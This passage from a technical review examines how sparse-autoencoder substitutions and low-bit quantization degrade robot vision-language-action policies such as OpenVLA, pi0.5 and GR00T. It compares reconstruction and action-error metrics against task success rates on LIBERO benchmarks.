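|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 0.911 | 0.0% | 68.0% |
| | 16 | 0.999 | 0.0% | |
| | 24 | 0.998 | 0.2% | |
| | 31 (last) | 0.995 | 34.8% | |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, PaliGemma | 0 | 0.982 | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| | 5 | 0.987 | 96.5% | |
| | 11 | 0.963 | 97.8% | |
| | 16 | 0.996 | 95.8% | |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, action expert | 0 | 0.997 | 96.5% | 96.4% |
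| | 5 | 0.997 | 95.8% | |
| | 11 | 0.984 | 95.8% | |
| | 17 (last) | 0.959 | 97.2% | |

The edit with the highest FVE, at OpenVLA's layer 16, produced no successes, while an edit with one of the lowest, at the last layer of the action expert, did no measurable harm. Chance can't explain the zeros, because no successes in 400 rollouts imply a true rate below about 1%. A bad training run is also an unlikely explanation. Three SAEs trained with different random seeds at OpenVLA's last layer all had an FVE of 0.995, but they averaged 32% success on the same 100 starting positions from the Goal suite, compared with 76% for the unedited policy.

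The FVE may also overstate how much these SAEs capture. At OpenVLA's layers 16 and 24, only about 3% of the 32,768 features were ever active. We might expect this if a few directions hold most of the variance, a problem Delisle and Tan found in language models. If the variance of OpenVLA's activations were as concentrated in one direction as that of Qwen-2.5-7B's, an FVE of 0.999 could leave almost 90% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Jin and colleagues did not measure this concentration, but they normalized the activations before training, which may have reduced the problem.

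### Discrete actions and stalls

Jin and colleagues blame OpenVLA's discrete action bins. A small reconstruction error can tip the choice to another bin, and the resulting movement changes the next camera image. Failed rollouts typically ended with the robot making near-zero movements until time ran out. If the arm doesn't move, the image doesn't change, and a policy that always picks the likeliest token will do the same thing again:

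$$\hat\pi(o_t)\approx 0 \;\Rightarrow\; o_{t+1}\approx o_t \;\Rightarrow\; \hat\pi(o_{t+1})\approx 0.$$

They think $\pi_{0.5}$ avoids this because a small change in its activations changes its continuous movements only slightly.

Stalls are a known weakness of OpenVLA. *OpenVLA* (2024), the paper that introduced the policy, reports that its developers had to delete steps with almost no movement from the training data because the policy otherwise learned to imitate them and froze indefinitely in certain states. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) ran unedited OpenVLA 500 times on the Long suite, and 51.6% of the rollouts succeeded. They found an SAE feature that became strongly active when the robot was nearly stationary close to the object it was meant to pick up. Of the 30 rollouts in which this feature was most active, 29 failed. The SAE substitution may therefore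 make an existing failure much more common.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) saw the same collapse with their own SAEs. Success was 0% at every layer of OpenVLA except the last, although the SAEs had an $R^2$ (the same measure as FVE) of 0.87 to 0.96. They also attribute the collapse to the bins, and add that OpenVLA generates an action's seven tokens in sequence, so one wrong token can affect those that follow.

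Neither team tested this explanation directly. They don't report how often a reconstruction changes the chosen bin on recorded images, how far the choice moves, or when the stalls begin. A shift to a neighboring bin can't explain much of the stalling, since each bin covers only about 0.4% of the range. Stopping a moving arm usually takes a much larger shift, which could happen if the policy gave moving and staying still nearly equal probability, or if the reconstruction error was large.

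### One large error or many small ones?

A success rate of zero could result from several kinds of failure. The edited policy might output almost no movement for the first image, in which case no errors have compounded and a test on a single recorded frame would detect the problem. It might match the original on every recorded image and fail only after its own small deviations lead it into unfamiliar situations. Or it might make errors at a few points along the original's path and be unable to recover from the stalls they cause. If each step independently had a 3% chance of triggering a permanent stall, only 0.2% of 200-step rollouts would avoid one, even though the two policies agreed on 97% of recorded frames.

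Because the edit is at OpenVLA's last layer, no later layer can amplify the error, and the edit doesn't alter the cached keys and values. The loss of 33 percentage points must therefore come from the action tokens that the edit changed directly and from the consequences of those changes.

There is also some evidence that the SAEs lose relevant information even on the original policy's rollouts. Jin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether an OpenVLA rollout had succeeded from its average activations. On the Spatial suite, the classifier's balanced accuracy was 0.98 with the real activations and 0.79 with the SAE features. But Rogers and colleagues, who used a different SAE at layer 0, could predict success about equally well from activations and SAE features.

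To separate the explanations, researchers could run the edited policy on images recorded from the original policy's successful rollouts and compare the two policies' movements at each step. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) uses this design to study how policies respond to instructions. The researchers recorded a policy's inputs each time it planned new movements in a successful rollout, then generated the actions again, changing only the instruction. Keeping the original instruction and running the policy on SAE reconstructions instead would measure per-step error without drift. Researchers could also run the original policy on images from the edited policy's rollouts. If the two policies disagreed more often on those images than on the recordings, that would point to compounding.

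Researchers could also hand control back to the original OpenVLA policy after the edited one stalls. Rogers and colleagues saved simulator states during rollouts and reran the policy from each one. They defined the "point of no return" as the moment after which no tested state gave the policy more than a 10% chance of success. If the original OpenVLA could finish the task from a stalled state, the edited policy would be responsible for the arm staying stuck. The original seems likely to succeed when the arm has stopped in midair, because the robot has lost only time.

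Jin and colleagues came closest to testing for compounding in an experiment on $\pi_{0.5}$. They removed one feature from the last layer of the action expert for different parts of the rollout, using 12 tasks with 15 starting positions each. Without the edit, the policy had succeeded from every starting position.

| Removed feature | Period | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | Last 10 steps before the expected finish | 83.9% |
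| Selected | Last 30 steps | 71.1% |
| Selected | An earlier 30 steps | 58.3% |
| Selected | Whole rollout | 16.7% |
| Random | Last 30 steps | 91.7% |

Removing the feature for longer did more damage, but this could happen without compounding. If a rollout contained three such 30-step periods and each independently left a 65% chance of success, removing the feature throughout would leave 27%. The results for individual tasks are more informative. Removing the feature throughout gave 0% success on ten tasks and 100% on the other two. On one Long task, neither 30-step removal caused any failures, but removing the feature throughout caused failure every time. Either the damage accumulated or the feature was essential at some other point. The second is less likely because the researchers had placed the earlier period where the feature was most active.

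Grant and colleagues removed features from GR00T N1.5, a three-billion-parameter policy, at different stages of the rollout. Removing them early lowered success by 29.7 points, almost as much as removing them throughout (30.5 points). Removing them in the middle or near the end lowered it by about 14 points. Early removal also lowered success more on the Long suite (44 points), where rollouts averaged 303 steps, than on Goal (27 points), where they averaged 108. Compounding would produce this pattern, since early errors have more time to grow. But the policy may also need these features most when it first reaches for an object, and the Long tasks are harder in other ways.

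### Removing single features

Substituting a reconstruction tests the combined effect of everything the SAE misses. To test individual features, Jin and colleagues used residual-preserving edits and set one feature at a time to zero throughout the rollout. They chose some features because their activity changed at key moments, such as a grasp, some because they were highly active on average, and some at random for comparison.

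| Part edited | Feature that changes at key moments | Feature with high average activity | Random feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | −19.2 points | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| PaliGemma, four layers | −0.7 to −2.7 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
| Action expert, four layers | −81.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

The action expert worked normally on reconstructions that missed 4% of the variance at its last layer, but removing one highly active feature there stopped it completely. What an edit removes can therefore matter much more than how much variance it leaves unexplained.

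PaliGemma tolerated the loss of any single feature the researchers tried removing, but not always the loss of several. When they removed 16 random features at its first layer, success ranged from 8% on the Goal suite to 77% on Long. The same edit at layer 16 had almost no effect. The action expert reads the keys and values of PaliGemma's layers, and an edit changes only those in later layers, so a late edit has fewer ways to affect the robot's movements.

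Any sufficiently large push to the activations might lower success, so a drop alone doesn't show that the SAE has found a special direction. Jin and colleagues therefore compared reducing a selected feature to 60% of its strength with moving the activation equally far in other directions. In the last layer of the action expert, success fell from 99% to 77% with the SAE feature and to 89% with a random direction. That random direction was the highest-ranked of 64, so it may have been more disruptive than a typical one. A principal component, one of the directions in which the activations vary most, gave 79.5%, which is statistically hard to distinguish from the SAE result. In OpenVLA, none of the edits had a detectable effect at this strength, so the comparison can't show whether its SAE feature was special.

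Small changes in edit strength can greatly change the success rate. When Jin and colleagues varied the strength of features in the action expert on the Long suite, success went from nearly zero to normal over a narrow range. At layer 11, the success rate was about 71% when features were reduced to 70% of their strength, and zero when the top-ranked features were removed entirely. Grant and colleagues saw a similarly steep change when they mixed in activations recorded during a different task. $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the instructed task in 97% of rollouts with no mixing, 54% when a quarter of the activation came from the other task, and 9% when half did.

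One plausible reason is that a grasp tolerates small deviations. Success hardly changes while the gripper stays within that tolerance, then drops quickly once typical deviations exceed it. An edit that appears harmless may therefore be only slightly weaker than one that makes almost every rollout fail.

### Movements that change without causing failure

An edit can also change the robot's movement substantially without changing whether it succeeds. In OpenVLA, when the robot succeeded both with and without the edit, removing the features that change at key moments shifted the gripper's path by 4.47 cm on average, compared with 1.84 cm for removing random features.

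In $\pi_{0.5}$, Jin and colleagues increased the strength of single features by half and measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. Two features, each in a different task, raised the bowl 6.1 cm and 7.2 cm higher than usual, and all 50 rollouts still succeeded. One of these features came from the random comparison group, so we can't credit the ranking method with finding it. In a follow-up with another SAE, amplifying a feature raised the bowl only about 0.9 cm higher at the best setting, and it produced no extra lift when the robot received an unrelated instruction.

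A robot can also succeed without following instructions. Given the unrelated instruction, the unedited robot still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 rollouts. Like Fei and colleagues, Grant and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs instructions on the Object suite, where it completed 96% of rollouts without one.

### Averaging over action tokens

A different edit also made $\pi_{0.5}$ fail. Its action expert generates 50 movements at a time and has a separate activation vector for each, $h_1,\dots,h_{50}$. Grant and colleagues compared SAEs that reconstruct each vector separately with SAEs that reconstruct only the average, $\bar h$, and replace all 50 vectors with the result. Across 18 layers and four suites, success was 89.9% without an edit, 81.3% with separate reconstructions and 3.3% with averaging, even though the $R^2$ was above 0.95.

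The likely explanation is that the $R^2$ measured the wrong thing. If $r$ is the reconstruction of the average, its total error over the 50 positions is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{50}\lVert h_i-r\rVert^2 \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{50}\lVert h_i-\bar h\rVert^2 \;+\; 50\,\lVert \bar h-r\rVert^2.$$

The averaged SAE is trained to reconstruct $\bar h$, so an $R^2$ computed against $\bar h$ covers only the last term. It ignores the differences between positions, which the edit erases completely. If those differences made up 20% of the variance, even a perfect reconstruction of the average would have an FVE of only 0.8 against the real activations. Grant and colleagues argue that the policy needs the differences to distinguish approaching an object from handling it and finishing the task. Since this information is already missing from the first plan, the policy can fail without errors compounding over later steps.

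Averaging was less harmful in PaliGemma's last four layers. Success on the Object suite was 60% to 85% with averaged reconstructions at those layers, compared with 0% at layers 0 to 12. Activations in the late layers may differ less from one position to the next.

Even with separate reconstructions, success depended on how many features the SAE could use. Grant and colleagues tested two layers of the action expert on all four suites. Their combined success rate was 45% with 32 active features and 85% with 128, compared with about 86% without an edit. The 81.3% average came from SAEs with 64 active features. Jin and colleagues also allowed 64 and found at least 95% success, but they tested only four layers of the action expert and used a smaller set of features. Reconstruction error can therefore lower the continuous policy's success rate, but an SAE with enough active features can leave it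 intact.

### Five policies compared

Grant and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more policies with continuous actions: OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5. These range from 450 million to seven billion parameters. The table gives averages over the layers they tested, and its reconstruction errors are for SAEs that treat each position separately.

| Policy | Reconstruction error ($1-R^2$) | Success without an edit | Separate reconstructions | Averaged reconstructions |
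|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.018 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.072 | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 0.008 | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 0.002 | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.010 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

The performance of SmolVLA and GR00T barely dropped with either method. X-VLA did much better with averaged reconstructions, even though averaging discards information. Grant and colleagues conclude that, within each of the three policies, activations are nearly the same at every position. If so, averaging loses little, and it may also cancel some of the errors the SAE introduces at individual positions.

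Reconstruction error is again a poor predictor of how far the success rate falls. OpenVLA-OFT had nine times as much error as X-VLA with separate reconstructions, but its success rate fell by 15 points, while X-VLA's fell by 45.

Even within a single policy, an SAE with lower reconstruction error can lead to less success. In GR00T, another type of SAE, trained to keep its features similar from one moment to the next, had slightly less reconstruction error than the ordinary SAE (0.008 against 0.010), but success was lower (76.2% against 80.0%). It also did worse in the other four policies. Its features at neighboring moments had become almost identical, which probably gave the policy less information about how far the task had progressed.

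### Output format, edit site and write-back

The best evidence that the output format matters comes from comparing OpenVLA with OpenVLA-OFT, which has the same seven-billion-parameter backbone. Reconstructions reduced OpenVLA to 0% at every layer but the last, while OpenVLA-OFT averaged 80%. But OpenVLA-OFT also predicts all its movements in one pass, so an early mistake can't influence later tokens of the same action. According to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), it also carries out eight movements before planning again, which leaves fewer decisions at which a stall could start. Testing a version of OpenVLA that kept the bins but planned eight movements at a time would help separate these effects. X-VLA's losses show that continuous actions alone don't guarantee robustness.

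The effect of an edit also depends on where it is made. Each layer adds its outputs to a running total called the residual stream, and an edit can replace either the whole total or only what one block adds. Jin and colleagues tried both at OpenVLA's last layer on the Spatial suite. Success was 67% when they replaced the whole residual stream and 83% when they replaced only the MLP's contribution. This complicates the comparison of the five policies, because Grant and colleagues edited only the MLP output in SmolVLA but the full residual stream in the others. SmolVLA's apparent robustness may be partly due to this difference.

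The effect of the edited layer's depth also differs between policies. Jin and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA performed best when the edit was at the last layer because the error had the least opportunity to grow. But in OpenVLA-OFT, success declined after layer 20 on all four suites, and in $\pi_{0.5}$ it hardly varied with depth. A layer that is safe to edit in one policy may therefore be a poor choice in another, even if they share a backbone.

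How researchers write the reconstruction back can matter even more. Grant and colleagues normally replaced the activation with the reconstruction, but they also tried averaged SAEs with residual write-back, which adds the SAE's edit to the original activation. In one test configuration for each policy, success rose from 0% to 73% in OpenVLA-OFT, from 2% to 82% in GR00T and from 3% to 100% in X-VLA. They did not test residual write-back with averaged SAEs on $\pi_{0.5}$.

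These results make the table harder to interpret. Grant and colleagues state that all its figures for averaged reconstructions come from replacement. But they write in their introduction that X-VLA and GR00T tolerate averaging as long as the reconstruction is written back as a residual, and both policies almost always failed under replacement in the configurations above. Both points are hard to reconcile with averages of 80% and 83%. Some of the apparent difference between architectures could come from differences in how the reconstructions were written back.

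Success with residual write-back is also weak evidence of the SAE's quality, because the original activation stays in place. Residual-preserving edits are useful for testing a feature in a policy that still works, but testing whether the SAE has captured the information the policy depends on requires full replacement. Jin and colleagues used the hooked success rate to choose where to test features, and the last layer was the only workable option in OpenVLA. Their results on individual OpenVLA features therefore come from SAEs whose reconstructions roughly halve the policy's success rate.

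## Why do compressed robot policies drift from the originals?

Quantization slightly changes nearly every weight in a network, whereas an SAE substitution replaces the activations of one layer. At 4 bits per weight, most robot policies still succeed about as often as the originals. At 1 or 2 bits, methods that work well for language models often lower a robot's success rate by several points or stop it from finishing tasks at all. *Quantizing in the Loop* (Chen, Chamadol and colleagues, 2026) traces these losses to two causes. One is "quantization drift", in which the compressed policy's own actions lead it into situations that the compression was not tuned for. The other is that compression distorts the information reaching the part of the network that generates movements, even in familiar situations. The paper's method, LoopQ, is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name by Bukhari and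 colleagues.

### Where quantization puts its error

At 2 bits per weight, large rounding errors are unavoidable, but a quantization method has some choice about where they fall. Many methods work through the network one layer at a time. They feed the layer recorded inputs, called calibration data, and look for rounded weights $\hat W$ that change its outputs as little as possible. For robot policies, the calibration data usually come from human demonstrations. If $x$ is the layer's input, the average squared change in its output is

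$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert(\hat W-W)x\rVert^2=\operatorname{tr}\bigl((\hat W-W)\,H\,(\hat W-W)^{\top}\bigr),\qquad H=\mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}].$$

The matrix $H$ records how large the inputs are in each direction and how they vary together. Even a large weight error adds almost nothing to this sum in directions where the calibration inputs are small, so the method puts most of its error there.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a two-weight layer, $y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Rounding the weights changes the output by $\Delta w_1x_1+\Delta w_2x_2$. If $x_2$ is nearly zero in every demonstration, the calibration data barely constrain $\Delta w_2$.

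For example, suppose $x_1$ is typically about 1 in the demonstrations, $x_2$ is typically about 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. Rounding errors of 0.01 in $w_1$ and 0.5 in $w_2$ give a typical output error of 0.011. Spreading the error evenly, with 0.1 in each weight, gives a typical output error of 0.1, so the uneven choice looks about nine times better. But if the robot enters a situation where $x_2$ is 1, the uneven choice can be wrong by 0.51, while the even one is wrong by at most 0.2.

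The same reasoning gives a general bound. If $H'$ describes the inputs the layer receives in use, then

$$\operatorname{tr}(\Delta W H'\Delta W^{\top})\;\le\;\operatorname{tr}(\Delta W H\,\Delta W^{\top})+\lVert H'-H\rVert_2\,\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2.$$

The first term on the right is the error on the calibration data. The second is the largest change in mean squared input along any direction, times the sum of the squared weight errors. In the example, nearly all the error in use comes from the second term, which a test on the calibration data cannot measure.

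### How the policy's actions expose the error

In ordinary use, a language model often receives text much like its calibration text, so it may rarely encounter these hidden errors. A robot's mistakes can expose them, because the resulting covariate shift can make the neglected inputs larger. In one rollout that Chen and colleagues recorded, the original GR00T N1.7, a newer version of the GR00T policy, opened a drawer after 19 decisions. From the same starting position and with the same random noise, a 2-bit version reached for the drawer above and stalled, and the correct drawer was still closed after 38 decisions.

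The shift away from the calibration inputs came from three sources: changes in lighting and color, changes in image geometry, and the states that the 2-bit policy reached. Those states accounted for an estimated 45% of the shift in the language model, 51% in the vision encoder, 48% to 57% in the attention layers of the action head (the part that generates movements), and up to 83% in the action head's other layers.

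These shares don't show how much of the shift compression caused. The calibration frames come from human demonstrations, and even the original policy doesn't move exactly as the demonstrators did. In *DyQ-VLA*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how far the gripper of $\pi_{0.5}$ strayed from matched demonstrations in successful LIBERO rollouts. The average distance was 60 mm for the original and 70 to 75 mm for several 4-bit versions, so most of the deviation existed before compression. Calibrating on states from the original policy's rollouts would show how much of the problem is specific to the compressed policy, but Chen and colleagues do not report that comparison.

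When the calibration data included the compressed policy's own states, output error on those states fell in 427 of GR00T's 432 layers. The median reduction was 14% in the action head and 3% in the backbone, the vision and language part of the network. Error on demonstrations rose, however. In the action head, each 1% increase in that error came with a 4.6% reduction in error on the policy's own states. A researcher who compared the two versions layer by layer on demonstrations would therefore choose the one that is less accurate on the states the robot actually reaches.

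The two-weight example does not fully explain this improvement. Recalibration arranged the errors so that they canceled, but did not reduce the error along individual principal directions of the inputs. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ tend to rise together in use, an error of +0.3 in one weight can offset an error of −0.3 in the other. Which errors cancel depends on how the inputs vary together, which can also differ between the demonstrations and the rollouts.

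### Calibrating on the policy's own states

The repair starts with a 2-bit policy calibrated on demonstrations. Chen and colleagues ran it 256 times in simulation and saved one state from each rollout. They combined these states with the demonstrations and with copies of the demonstration frames with altered lighting or cropping, then quantized the original policy again. Like DAgger, this method adds states that the learner reaches, but it needs no action labels or training because each layer's original weights provide the correct output.

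The new policy will reach somewhat different states from the one that produced the data, so in principle the procedure should be repeated until the states stop changing. In practice, a second round changed the input statistics much less than the first (by about 5% in the action head, compared with 27%). It also did not improve the success rate, which was 57.5% after one round and 56.7% after two.

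Evidence is mixed on whether the policy's own states account for the gain. On 1,000 LIBERO-Plus tasks with a changed camera viewpoint or starting pose, GR00T succeeded 55.9% of the time when calibrated on demonstrations. Adding only the policy's own states lowered this to 54.8%, adding only the altered images lowered it to 55.4%, and adding both raised it to 57.5%. Differences this small could be chance. Bukhari and colleagues estimate that their own paired tests, which used at least twice as many tasks, reliably detect differences of 1.9 to 2.5 points.

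The choice of rollouts also affects robustness. When every rollout began from the same starting pose, robustness to new viewpoints improved by 3.6 points, but robustness to new starting poses fell by 4.8. Those rollouts covered fewer positions than the demonstrations. Even the better version used states only from the first 40% of each rollout's decisions, so it probably missed many of the states where drift is greatest.

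### A constant offset in what the action head reads

The other cause does not depend on drift. In $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T, the action head gets information about the images and the instruction only by attending to the backbone. Chen and colleagues call the result of each attention step a readout. They gave the original $\pi_{0.5}$ and a 2-bit version the same recorded inputs at all 19 decisions of a rollout. The 2-bit version's readouts differed from the original's by nearly the same amount, and in nearly the same direction, every time.

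Drift could not have caused this offset because the inputs were identical, so an open-loop test can detect it. Calibration on demonstrations does not prevent the offset because the objective is computed separately for each layer and does not account for what the action head will use. Like any systematic error, the offset can still contribute to drift.

To correct it, Chen and colleagues kept the 2-bit codes and fine-tuned the small tables and scaling factors that turn those codes into weights. They trained only on demonstration frames, penalizing differences from the original's readouts and action-head output. On GR00T, success rose from 57.5% to 57.9% when they matched only the output, to 58.6% when they matched only the readouts, and to 60.4% when they matched both.

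The table gives success rates after each step. The calibration step includes both the policy's own states and the altered images.

| Version | GR00T, 2 bits, LIBERO-Plus | $\pi_{0.5}$, 2 bits, LIBERO-Plus | $\pi_{0.5}$, 2 bits, LIBERO | $\pi_{0.5}$, 1 bit, LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (16 bits) | 61.8% | 76.5% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Calibrated on demonstrations | 55.9% | 72.6% | 97.6% | 65.6% |
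| With closed-loop calibration | 57.5% | 73.4% | 98.1% | 73.9% |
| With readout alignment as well | 60.4% | 74.9% | 97.6% | 80.0% |

At 2 bits, aligning the readouts recovered almost twice as much success as changing the calibration data, without further rollouts. A large part of the damage was therefore ordinary per-step error that the usual layer-by-layer objective doesn't measure. The two repairs also overlap, because the new calibration reduced GR00T's action error by about 10% on fixed, held-out observations. Some of its benefit may therefore have nothing to do with drift.

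The 1-bit results are the best evidence for the calibration step, which produced a gain of 8.3 points over 2,000 rollouts, too large to be chance. Success rose most on the Long suite, from 28% to 44%, as expected if the new calibration reduces drift. But at 2 bits, calibration did not help on the perturbed Long tasks, where success fell from 62.9% to 58.5% for $\pi_{0.5}$ and stayed at about 43% for GR00T. It also made no difference on SimplerEnv Bridge, another set of simulated tasks, with 512 successes in 840 rollouts compared with 514.

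On a real robot arm, $\pi_{0.5}$ with both repairs succeeded in 58 of 75 trials, compared with 59 for the original and 49 for a 2-bit version made with the standard method. Chen and colleagues collected the calibration states for this test on the arm itself.

### When action error and success disagree

Bukhari and colleagues tested whether per-step action error predicts success for policies with 3 to 8 bits per weight. They compared generic quantization methods with two designed for robots, ActQuant and QuantVLA. RTN simply rounds the weights and needs no calibration data. AWQ rescales the weights according to activation size, and GPTQ minimizes the layer-by-layer error described above. The table gives action error relative to the original's movements and the change in success in percentage points. The error figures are not comparable between the two policies.

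| Policy and method | Action error | Change on LIBERO | Change on LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, RTN, 8 bits | 0.2% | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, GPTQ, 4 bits | 2.2% | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, RTN, 4 bits | 2.5% | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, AWQ, 4 bits | 3.6% | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, ActQuant, 4 bits | 3.3% | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, ActQuant, 3 bits | 8.8% | −2.5 | −5.3 |
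| GR00T N1.5, GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.5% | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| GR00T N1.5, RTN, 4 bits | 1.6% | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.5, QuantVLA, 4 bits | 15% | −0.2 | −4.2 |

Among the generic methods on $\pi_{0.5}$, action error varied about 20-fold with no measurable difference in success. Yet AWQ and ActQuant had similar errors at 4 bits, and only ActQuant succeeded less often on the perturbed tasks. This might be because ActQuant also rounds activations to 8 bits and runs in a different program, although each version was compared with an unquantized policy in the same program. Plain rounding to 3 bits in ActQuant's program lowered success by 4.8 points, about as much as ActQuant did at 3 bits, so the loss is not unique to ActQuant's way of choosing bits.

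An average over frames can also miss a rare failure. With AWQ, an activation in $\pi_{0.5}$ on a single frame exceeded the largest number that the 16-bit format can hold. The program crashed, and 68 rollouts counted as failures. AWQ's average action error of 3.6% did not reflect this overflow.

These results are limited evidence against action error as a predictor of success in general, because the averages come from only 16 frames for $\pi_{0.5}$ and six for GR00T. The mean error between 4-bit RTN and another implementation of the original was 12%, but one frame accounted for most of it and the median was 2%. Action error might predict success better if it were measured on a larger sample weighted toward difficult moments.

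Action error did sometimes predict the drop in success rate. QuantVLA had by far the largest error on GR00T and the largest drop on LIBERO-Plus. Standard LIBERO showed almost no drop, although it is a closed-loop test. The drop also grew with the difficulty of the perturbation. At the mildest level, QuantVLA succeeded 88.8% of the time and the original 87.0%, but at the hardest level it succeeded 43.8% of the time and the original 56.2%. Bukhari and colleagues suggest that a small error matters most when the policy is already unsure what to do, which fits the earlier account of near-ties.

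Their results also test the idea that calibration leaves errors that don't show up on the demonstrations but affect states the robot reaches later. GPTQ uses calibration data to tailor its errors to the demonstrations, while RTN uses none. If this mattered at 4 bits, GPTQ should be less robust than RTN on perturbed tasks. The differences between them ranged from −0.6 to +0.7 points across the four policies, and none was statistically significant. Hidden errors may therefore matter mainly at 1 or 2 bits, where rounding errors are much larger.

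UniVLA was the only policy for which generic 4-bit methods caused significant losses under perturbation, with AWQ lowering its success by 4.3 points. UniVLA generates discrete action tokens, as OpenVLA does, so this result fits the suspicion that discrete actions made OpenVLA fragile under SAE substitution. However, UniVLA differs from the other policies in many other ways.

Even a change that leaves every weight alone may reduce success. $\pi_{0.5}$ generates movements by gradually refining random noise, and ActQuant's program reuses the same noise at every decision. When Bukhari and colleagues fixed the noise in their own program, the unquantized policy's success on perturbed tasks fell from 86.6% to 84.8%, though the difference was not significant after they corrected for multiple tests. If the drop is real, one possible reason is that an uncertain policy with fixed noise keeps repeating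 the same failed movement, much as OpenVLA does when it stalls.

### Measuring deviation during a rollout

*ActQuant* (Akbari, Akbari et al., 2026) compares ActQuant with RTN by measuring how far a compressed policy's actions are from the original's in the states the compressed policy itself reaches. The measurements cover 50 rollouts on LIBERO's Goal suite, with the backbone compressed to an average of 2.5 bits per weight.

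| Decisions since the start | Deviation with ActQuant | Deviation with RTN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.076 | 0.086 | 1.13 |
| 10–19 | 0.102 | 0.147 | 1.44 |
| 30 or more | 0.116 | 0.131 | 1.12 |

The two versions deviated from the original by similar amounts at first, but by the middle of the rollout RTN's deviation was 44% larger. ActQuant succeeded in 38 of the 50 rollouts and RTN in six. Most of the RTN rollouts had failed by 30 decisions, so the last row, where the gap in deviation seems to close, covers only the few still running.

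The widening gap is consistent with compounding but doesn't prove it. The middle of a rollout may contain more grasps and other delicate movements, and RTN may be worse at those even on the original's path. Measuring both versions on the original's states at the same stage of the task would distinguish between the two explanations.

Akbari and colleagues also see signs of compounding in the results by suite. At 2.5 bits, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 97% of rollouts on Spatial and 98% on Object, but only 74% on Goal and 74% on Long. They attribute the lower rates to the Goal and Long tasks being longer. But length can't explain the result for Goal, where successful rollouts took about as many steps as on Spatial in tests by Zheng and colleagues. Their 4-bit ActQuant policy averaged 181 steps on Goal, 177 on Spatial and 236 on Long.

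A more likely explanation for the Goal result is that Goal's tasks share the same scene and differ only in the instruction. A policy that has lost some of its ability to follow instructions would fail there, but might still do well on Object, where policies can often succeed without an instruction. The losses with QuantVLA fit this explanation. On the perturbed tasks, Bukhari and colleagues measured a loss of 12.3 points on Goal and none on Long.

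Comparisons within the same suite give better evidence that errors build up. On Long, ActQuant at 3 bits lowered $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate from 93.8% to 87.0%, while the rates on Spatial, Object and Goal changed by at most two points.

### The same error at different moments

A robot can usually correct a small mistake while its arm is moving through empty space, but the same mistake during a grasp can ruin the task. In the first version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues tested this with OpenVLA on LIBERO. They took successful rollouts of the original policy, replaced a single action with one from a 4-bit version, and returned control to the original. They repeated this for each time step over many rollouts.

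Success remained high even at the steps where the 4-bit action differed most from the original's. To measure how much a mistake matters, they divided the robot's final deviation $D_T$ by the size of the error $e_t$ they had introduced:

$$s_t=\frac{D_T}{e_t}.$$

This sensitivity stayed low during large movements and rose sharply during fine manipulation. It correlated at 0.90 with a measure of how small the robot's movements were, and at 0.87 with sudden changes in rotation. The first correlation may be partly an artifact, because if errors also tend to be smaller during fine movements, dividing by them raises the ratio even if the final deviation is unchanged.

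A later version of the paper shows the effect without quantization. The robot recovered from an offset added to its action at one moment but not from the same offset added at another. Offsets of equal size at the same moment also led to different outcomes depending on their direction. Averaging the action error over frames discards both the timing and the direction.

In the 4-bit experiment, the original policy made every later decision, so the results show how recoverable single errors are, but not whether errors grow when the compressed policy stays in control.

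In the later version, Zheng and colleagues built a policy that uses more precise activations at sensitive moments. When they shuffled the order of the precision levels, so that the extra precision no longer came when it was needed, the gripper's average distance from the demonstrations rose from 55 to 66 mm, but success on LIBERO fell only from 97.8% to 96.7%. The timing of an error can therefore change the robot's path considerably without making it fail much more often.

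Even a deviation that the robot corrects can make a task take longer. With $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO, a 4-bit ActQuant policy succeeded almost as often as the original (96.5% compared with 97.0%), but its successful rollouts took 191 steps instead of 160. Each decision was 10% faster, but the robot needed more of them, so the total computing time per task increased. These comparisons depend heavily on the setup, though. Zheng and colleagues report 16% success for a 4-bit GPTQ version of $\pi_{0.5}$, whereas Bukhari and colleagues measured about 97%.

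### What action error can still tell a researcher

Action error is most useful for comparing versions made in nearly the same way. Akbari and colleagues tried two ways of dividing the same number of bits among the layers of $\pi_{0.5}$ and kept everything else fixed. The version with 31% less action error on recorded frames succeeded in 86.0% of 800 rollouts, compared with 83.1% for the other. That difference is small enough to be chance, but higher action error also accompanies lower success when ActQuant reduces $\pi_{0.5}$ from 4 to 3.5 to 3 bits. Action error rises from 3.3% to 8.1% to 8.8%, and success on LIBERO falls from 96.6% to 96.0% to 94.5%.

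Comparisons between different methods are less reliable. Rejecting the generic versions with the most error would have discarded policies that worked as well as the original, and a small error does not guarantee safety. An unusually large error, such as QuantVLA's 15%, is still a good reason to run rollouts under harder conditions before trusting an unchanged score on standard LIBERO.

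## Does compression damage language-model agents, and do their scores show it?

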